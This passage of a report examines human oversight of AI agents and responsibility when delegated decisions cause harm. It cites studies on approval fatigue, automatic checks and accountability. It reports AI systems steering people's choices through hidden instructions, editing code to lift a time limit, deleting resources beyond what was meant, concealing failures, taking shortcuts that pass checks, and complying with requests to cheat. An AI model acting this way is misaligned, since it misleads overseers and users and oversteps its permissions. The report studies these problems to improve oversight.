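The researchers warn against concluding from this that the analysts kept control of the decision that mattered most. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. By the time the analysts reached the final decision, their estimate was already above or below the board's threshold, mostly because of the agent's choices. An overseer who carefully reviews only the conclusion may therefore be too late to change much.

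### Influence and error

The 86% figure measures the agent's influence and is not an error rate. Yield per hectare is as good a measure as yield per unit of cost, so an analyst did nothing wrong merely by adopting the agent's choice. The agent may even have saved the analyst the time of choosing between two equally good methods.

The analyses done with the agent seem, if anything, to have been better. Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses (about six of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% (about three of 50) of those done with the agent. It also reports a median time of 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. Because the 11 chose to work without AI, they may have differed from the others in skill or care.

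*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but finished less of it.

Influence clearly becomes error when the adviser favours a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Some of the AI advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times, and at least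 three-quarters of the participants still called them helpful. People lost something by following this advice, whereas the cooperative's analysts may not have lost anything.

An AI's influence can also improve people's judgement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings. On average, AI advice moved them away from their initial leanings, even though the model flattered them and tended to offer arguments for what they already thought. Much of that movement may have come from people learning something they had not considered.

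The harm to the cooperative is that its board believes it is getting independent judgement when it may not be. It hired an expert partly for that judgement, and the expert's signature is supposed to guarantee that somebody weighed the alternatives. According to KIberblick, the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so an analyst who didn't ask had little to weigh. A reviewer who looked only for mistakes would not notice this, because the analysis contained none. Some of the choices also depended partly on whose interests the cooperative should serve, such as whether a gain on a small farm counts as much as a gain on a large one, and the board might well have wanted to settle that itself.

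It is uncertain how far the result applies elsewhere. The researchers told the agent to take a side, which may have made it more persuasive than usual. The study used only one task, with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) considers the task low-stakes and fairly value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence when a decision matters more to them. Analysts who expected to defend their choices before a real board might have asked for the alternatives more often.

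Agents favour some options even without hidden instructions. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten organisations each hired an analyst and all ten analysts used that agent, their reports could agree because the agent tends to choose the same options, and a reader might mistake them for ten independent confirmations.

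## Supervising AI agents that carry out whole tasks

The analysts who worked on the farming cooperative's data took part in the decisions that the agent influenced, but someone who hands an AI agent a whole task may never see most of the decisions behind the result. If the cooperative's board had asked an agent whether the programme raised productivity, the agent would have chosen the data, the method and the order of the work, and might have changed all three as it went. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), describe this as delegating discretion, the judgement about how to do a task, as well as the work itself. The overseer then has to check choices that nobody listed beforehand.

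### From goal to plan to execution

An agent's language model turns the person's goal into a plan, which the agent carries out with its tools. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the person asked for and what the agent does.

An agent may plan for a different goal from the one the user had in mind, because ordinary requests leave a lot out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the versions of a project in which programmers keep separate changes. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could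 have belonged to someone else.

A good plan can also go wrong when the agent meets an obstacle. In 2024 Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, and limited how long each experiment could run. Passi and Singh report that when experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Failures are hardest to notice when the answer looks right. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent received data from videos of fruit flies near a small light and had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The scientists expected it to average each fly's speed in each condition, then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the permitted margin. When the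 team reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly with plenty of data to stand for the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

Suppose five flies move at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 10, so an agent that measured only the third fly would get the right answer, but if it measured only the fifth, its answer would be 60% too high. Either way, it would miss the variation between flies, which scientists need to judge whether the light had any effect.

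### What an overseer needs

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight. The table applies them to the fruit-fly task.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | In the fruit-fly task |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An understanding of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail | Awareness that an agent may take a shortcut and still get a plausible number |
| Observation | A view of the steps and assumptions behind the result | A record of which flies went into the average |
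| Control | The power to limit or direct the agent's work | An instruction to calculate each fly's average first |
| Intervention | The chance to stop or correct the agent in time | Rejecting the analysis before anyone relies on it |

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, since a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh examined, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, and sometimes to control the agent, but neglected knowledge and observation. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done, and the market tends to reward agents that finish without interrupting the user.

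Overseers need time, training and the authority to stop the work, as well as better software. Passi and Singh hold the organisations that deploy agents responsible for providing these three things, and warn that overseers without such support become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little control over.

### Steering, monitoring and auditing

Overseers can act before the agent starts, while it works or after it finishes, which Passi and Singh call steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers who regularly used programming agents how they did each.

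Steering includes setting limits, such as which files the agent may open, and giving guidance, such as background information or part of a solution. Some of the developers kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. One had learned not to let an agent work unsupervised on a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere.

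Deciding how much to specify is hard. The biologists could have told the agent to average each fly separately, which might have prevented the shortcut. But a person who writes out every step has already done much of the work, and can rule out only the mistakes they foresee. The laboratory compared sparse prompts, which gave the goal, data and desired output, with full prompts that also described intermediate steps. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt but cost more to run with the full one.

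Monitoring an agent can catch a mistake before later steps build on it, but the developers rarely did it. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the others only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through a task was unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers saw little need to watch because they had given the agents small, quick tasks. People who delegate work lasting hours may behave differently.

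Passi and Singh recommend showing overseers a few cues that reveal a serious problem at a glance, instead of a scrolling log of everything. In another of the laboratory's tasks, a graph traced the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which alternate when it walks. If the lines did not alternate, the lead researcher knew that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But even a good cue can miss errors. If an agent shifted every label by one video frame, the graph could still look normal.

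Auditing is the most common practice, and it can take longer than the task. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it to name the two US presidents' birth cities that are farthest apart from west to east. To produce those two names, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

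The developers therefore took shortcuts. Many read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Several trusted the agent in unfamiliar areas, where they were least able to check its work. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

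Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. Some are riskier than others. The fruit-fly analysis would have passed a test that checked only the final numbers, and two agents can agree because they share a fault. The interviews cannot show how often the shortcuts let errors through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

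Supervisors cannot depend on an agent's explanation of its own actions, because it may be incomplete or wrong. The reasoning that frontier models display is also becoming a less complete record for overseers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Approving actions or interrupting them

A programming agent can ask permission before each action, which keeps the person in the loop, or work until someone interrupts, which puts the person on the loop. Requiring approval can prevent a harmful action, but the person has to review every harmless one too. Interrupting takes less effort, but the person has to notice the problem in time, so it offers little protection against a command that deletes a database in a second.

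In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people divide their supervision between the two in Claude Code, the agent that the cooperative's analysts used. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

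Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). These questions help when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but Anthropic warns that it may ask at the wrong moments. An agent that considers a shortcut acceptable, as the one in the fly laboratory apparently did, has no reason to ask about it.

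Factors other than experience may explain why people's behaviour changed. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, and they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they disliked. Software is unusually easy to test, so people may be slower to stop requiring approval in fields such as law or medicine.

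### Safeguards and irreversible actions

Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

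Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

A Claude model made these classifications, and Anthropic's own checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats the involvement figures as upper bounds, although some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

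Anthropic's figure for irreversible actions cannot show what share of tasks includes a step that nobody can undo, because the study sampled single actions and could not link them into whole tasks. Long tasks with many small steps therefore count for more. If every task consisted of editing 124 files and then emailing a customer, only 0.8% of actions would be irreversible, but every task would include one.

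### What approval catches

Users often seem to approve agents' requests with little checking. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and by August the figure was 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic also planted some dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. An automatic check, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, stopped 89%. 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, adds that testers refused about 17% early in a session but about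 5% after more than 50 requests.

In the same account, the automatic check stopped 937 commands and the testers stopped 143, but only six of those 143 had got past the check. Adding human approval to the check would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, so they were even less useful as a second line of defence than their overall catch rate suggests.

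The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting a real database. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking for approval. But in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation that the check resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

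Data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and counted harmful actions at least as serious as deleting records from a live database. According to 华尔街见闻, such actions occurred without a clear request from the user in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But flagged sessions are not typical, and people who chose the automatic check may have been doing different work.

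In August, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for most plans. Its current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists the check as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor. The February figures therefore describe people who started from a different setting. In March, when an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, Anthropic said the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

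People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions, is consistent with this. It found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people still read the plans, but it does not show that they catch more errors in them, because people can reject a plan to refine it.

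An automatic check also covers only part of the overseer's job. It blocks actions that are dangerous or that the user did not authorise. Using one fly to represent a group damages no files and exposes no passwords, so such a check would have let the analysis through, and someone who understood the science still had to find the mistake.

### Whether experienced users supervise less

Anthropic concludes from its February study that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight. It argues that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval for every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

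Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are much less optimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that the way companies build and deploy agents weakens the oversight that safety is supposed to depend on. Theirs is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* and the interview study, so the three works do not independently support one another.

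They argue that users want the task finished but must also judge whether each step is safe and correct, and that the agent produces more material than users can review. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, an average turn contained 2,400 words of output, which takes about ten minutes to read, while the typical turn in the February study lasted about 45 seconds. After many routine approvals, people judge by habit and struggle to return to careful thought when an unusual request arrives. Mitchell and colleagues add that long reliance on agents may erode the skills that checking requires.

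Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which can arise without any developer intending it. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly, and if developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Overseers scrutinise these even less, so their next approvals are a worse guide to quality. There is evidence for parts of this argument, including that people prefer models that flatter them and that agents sometimes conceal failures, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that followed a model through the whole loop.

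Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, often over many steps that the person has to keep in mind. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not that these would solve the problem, since tired people may not read them and a wrong explanation can mislead. They also dispute that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, saying that nobody has shown this and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will still fail at times.

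The reply about adaptation is only partly convincing, because the February figures suggest that people do change how they supervise. It is still uncertain whether the new way works. Both sides reject requiring approval for every action, and Mitchell and colleagues want to reserve approval for decisions that need human judgement. They and Anthropic disagree about whether watching and interrupting, as people do it in practice, is effective oversight.

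The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for Anthropic's view than it appears. Across all users, only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they interrupt to provide context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

Experienced users' turns may also contain more work. Anthropic found that one prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. If experienced users resemble the experts and new users the novices, experienced users interrupted about 0.75 times per 100 actions and new users about once, even though experienced users interrupted nearly twice as often per turn. The same behaviour can therefore look like more supervision or less, depending on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action.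 The comparison is rough because expertise in a task is different from experience with Claude Code.

Neither count measures how many errors people missed. The experiment with 1,053 testers measured that for approval, and its result strongly supports Mitchell and colleagues' concern about fatigue. A similar experiment could plant errors in the middle of an agent's work and compare how many new and experienced users catch when they watch and interrupt. It should include faulty methods as well as dangerous commands, since an overseer may be good at spotting one and poor at the other. Until such results exist, an organisation that replaces approval with watching has little basis for assuming that its overseers catch more errors, or for widening their span of control.

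## Responsibility when a delegated decision does harm

When an overseer misses an agent's mistake and somebody gets hurt, who is to blame usually depends on two conditions, knowledge and control. A person meets both if they knew or should have known the relevant facts and could have prevented the harm. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle doesn't meet the knowledge condition. A colleague who sees the mistake through a locked glass door knows about it but can't stop it, so the control condition isn't met.

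### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody meets both conditions. He starts with ordinary products. Users learn from a manual or common knowledge what a product will do in normal use, and this passes control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that works properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

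A machine that learns during use upsets this division, because its behaviour changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adjusts its own program to the flow of passengers. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but could not have predicted what the lift would do that morning. Nor could the manufacturer have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error. The argument has four steps:

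1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough knowledge and control.
2. A machine that learns during use can do things that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or prevent.
3. Some of those things will do harm.
4. For those harms, neither the maker nor the operator is to blame.

A responsibility gap arises when an AI system causes harm and no person seems to have had enough knowledge or control to be blamed. Systems that keep learning after release can create such a gap. Many current AI systems do not keep learning, but they can still create one if they are given instructions and files that their developers never saw and respond in ways nobody could predict.

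Matthias argues that the obvious solution, having an expert check everything the machine does, is often impossible. He discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and notes that nobody would need it if an expert could check every result. He also thinks that society will not give such machines up.

It is not always a problem when nobody is to blame for a harm. Matthias himself describes a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, while radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. The absence of anyone to blame is more troubling when someone chose to delegate the decision to a machine and benefited from it.

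### Three replies and one death

Suppose a hospital lets its X-ray system file "normal" reports by itself, and the system keeps learning from radiologists' corrections. Most of the hospital's X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain, a tube that doctors have already inserted to let the trapped air out. Over several months, the system comes to identify collapsed lungs by the drain instead of by the lung itself. A patient then arrives with a collapsed lung and no drain, the system reports her X-ray as normal, and she dies. The developer's tests before the sale had found no such fault, the hospital's managers had seen good results, and no radiologist looked at the X-ray.

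One reply to Matthias is that the managers are responsible because they chose to delegate. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) shows how responsibility can go back to an earlier choice with the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still to blame for deciding to drink and drive. It also mentions that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot then blame the coin.

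But the drunk driver knew what kind of harm to expect. The hospital's managers knew that the system would make mistakes, but perhaps not that it could come to rely on drains. If specialists had already warned about such shortcuts and the managers never checked for them, the managers should have known, and the reply succeeds. If nobody had come across the problem before, the managers are still responsible for accepting a risk of error, but it would be unfair to blame them as if they had ignored a warning.

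Managers who know that about 50 patients a month will get a wrong report can be held responsible for accepting that number, even if they do not know who the patients will be. Matthias therefore goes too far in arguing that statistics do not settle who is responsible. His reason is that knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly guarantees nothing about a particular lift.

Another reply is that developers, deployers and users share the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a pilot who depends on an automatic collision-avoidance system, and therefore on the engineers, inspectors and mechanics behind it. The pilot has a duty to check that the system will let him do his job. If he has checked what he can, responsibility for an accident may lie with the engineers, inspectors or mechanics.

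In the hospital, the developer knew that learning systems can take shortcuts, and the radiologists knew that most of their films of collapsed lungs showed drains, but nobody knew both. If the developer should have asked about the films, or the hospital should have described them, sharing responsibility works well because it identifies who failed to pass something on. But it cannot create blame where everyone did what others could reasonably expect. Sharing responsibility can also make it harder to establish what happened, because responsibility is harder to assign as a system grows more complex, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains.

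The hospital could also accept responsibility in advance by promising, before it switches the system on, to investigate any harm, explain it to the patient's family and pay compensation, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. This reply works best for the unforeseen death, but it does not make anyone guilty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note a similar difference in law, where some kinds of liability require only a fairly simple causal link, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

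Accepting responsibility makes sense only for someone with the power to change or withdraw the system. If a hospital asked the radiologist on duty to sign reports she never saw, her signature would give her no more control over them.

The responsibility gap is therefore real but narrower than Matthias suggests. It remains when everyone took reasonable care and the harm still happened. Even then, the family can get an explanation and compensation.

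### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent responsibility gaps through design. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, and neither requires a person to approve each action.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human reasons relevant to the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. One tests for it by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It answered correctly only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animals.

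**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

A driverless shuttle on a fenced track could pass both tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if it had its own lane. If the shuttle reliably obeys signals and stops for obstacles, and the fence keeps people off the track, it responds to every reason likely to matter there, which satisfies tracking. It also satisfies tracing if the transport manager has seen the test results, knows that the shuttle cannot cope with pedestrians, and accepts that people will hold her responsible if she opens the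 fence.

The X-ray system fails the tracking condition because it missed a collapsed lung that it would have reported if the same patient had already had a drain. It also fails the tracing condition if the developer understands the danger of shortcuts but expects the hospital to answer for the system's use, while the managers accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it, and call it a responsibility gap. Training the managers could fix the tracing failure, but the system would still fail the tracking condition because it relies on drains.

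A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot obey the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and she understands what she is doing. The conditions make it clear whom to blame for the attack, but they do not prevent it. They also leave open the moral questions of whose reasons a system should follow and how reliably it has to follow them.

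The conditions do not refute Matthias either, because a machine whose behaviour nobody can understand fails the tracing condition and is the kind that produces the gap he describes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would respond by changing the machine, its surroundings or people's training until somebody understands it well enough, whereas Matthias thinks that society needs machines that nobody can fully predict. The shuttle supports the case for redesign, because the fence removes most of the situations that its operators would otherwise have to predict. A hospital has fewer such options, since it cannot turn away patients with unusual lungs.

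### The moral crumple zone

A harmful decision can leave a responsibility gap, where nobody seems to be to blame, or people may blame someone who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

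One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with a filter whose blockage set off the accident. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error.

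Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians could tell only from patients who felt pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had had months to find the fault, and the press blamed the computer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. The operator's position also matters, since the staff at Three Mile Island, unlike the Therac-25 technicians, could at least see that something was wrong.

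### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no pedestrian crossing. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

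| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1.0 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
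| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The NTSB found that an attentive driver would likely have had time to prevent the death or reduce the force of the collision. Based on a police estimate of its braking ability, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at its normal speed. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would therefore have had to notice the woman about 2.6 seconds before impact to stop completely. She appears on the car's video only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night could see considerably further than the video suggests.

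The driver was not attentive. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. She looked down there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's own display, but the car recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash.

Once the system had failed, however, its alert came too late to help the driver, sounding when the car was less than four metres from the woman. Only constant watching by the driver could have saved the woman, but the driver had already travelled the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

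Uber had made several decisions that left everything to the driver:

- Its engineers had not designed the system to consider people who cross away from a crossing. Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it also discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path.
- They delayed emergency braking by a second because they worried about false alarms, and gave the driver no warning during that second.
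- If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system did not brake hard to make it less severe.
- Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.
- It had gone over to using only one operator per car, and the NTSB found its supervision of those operators ineffective.

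Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with complacency; the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal blame, but Elish reports that soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

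Only the driver received a criminal punishment. Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for holding Uber criminally liable. The driver was charged with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Several people had enough knowledge and control to be blamed for the Tempe crash, so it is not a responsibility gap. The driver deserved some of the blame, because she knew her job was to watch the road and could have done it. That makes Tempe a less clear moral crumple zone than Three Mile Island. But Uber's managers and engineers had more control than she did. They could have kept a second operator, allowed harder braking or checked the recordings of drivers at work, and they had months to decide, while she had a few seconds. The punishment was unfair mainly in how it was divided.

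The tracking and tracing conditions lead to a similar judgement. Uber's car slowed for hazards that fitted its categories but did not respond to a pedestrian in the middle of the road, so it failed the tracking condition. The tracing condition is harder to judge because it requires someone who understood the system's limits and expected to answer for them. Uber's engineers knew about the braking delay, but they relied on the driver to deal with emergencies.

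### How delegation affects honesty

Delegation can also change what people are willing to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a dice game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die in private and earned one US cent for each point reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

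The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each result | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
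| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were similar.

Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who programs a machine to report a six when the die shows a two has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. This explanation fits the low honesty rates when people instructed the machine through examples or goals. It does not explain why honesty also fell from 95% to 75% when they wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Writing a rule once may feel less dishonest than lying ten times, though the experiment did not test this.

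The rates could also have differed partly because the dial had five settings between its extremes, while participants with examples had only three choices. But the main results held when the researchers compared the dice reports themselves and when they changed the dial's labels.

A rule that excuses people who did not know what a machine would do would reward managers for giving vague instructions. A sales manager who tells an agent to "maximise sign-ups" could later deny having asked it to mislead customers. In the experiment, ignorance would have been a poor excuse, because a separate group mostly predicted correctly what a machine trained on each set of examples would do. Holding people responsible for the choice to delegate handles this well, because it covers likely results they could foresee, even if they never spelled them out.

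### Whether machines obey dishonest instructions

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. A further experiment used a tax game, in which participants earned money and had to declare it, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income, slightly less than the 85.0% they intended human agents to declare. Vague controls such as the dial therefore seem to matter more than whether the agent is a machine.

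Human and machine agents differed far more in how often they complied with instructions to cheat than in the instructions they received. When Köbis and colleagues passed on instructions to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Language models complied about 95% of the time in the dice game and 60% in the tax game. The dice-game rate was 98% for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 79% for Llama 3.3. A manager who asks an employee to cheat risks a refusal, and delegating to these models removed much of that risk.

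Warnings reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. The warnings were a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that false reports of dice rolls are dishonest, and a ban on misreporting the rolls. The ban worked best when it came at the end of the user's own instructions. A company would find it hard to prevent dishonesty in general this way, because someone would have to write a separate ban for each task and make sure that users could not remove it.

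These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for the much more capable agents of 2026. Even within the experiment, more capable models did not always refuse more often. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the only one that mostly refused to cheat in the dice game after every kind of warning. Köbis and colleagues could not explain this, but suggested that developers may have trained the newer models more heavily to please users.

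The stakes in these games were small, since cheating at dice cost only the researchers money and participants risked neither their jobs nor a fine. People might be more careful in a company where an auditor could read their instructions to the agent. But Köbis and colleagues point out that if cheap agents led people to delegate more often, dishonest requests would do more harm even if their rate stayed the same. They recommend that people always have the option to do a task themselves, and 74% of participants said they would prefer to do so in future.

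### How responsible overseers feel

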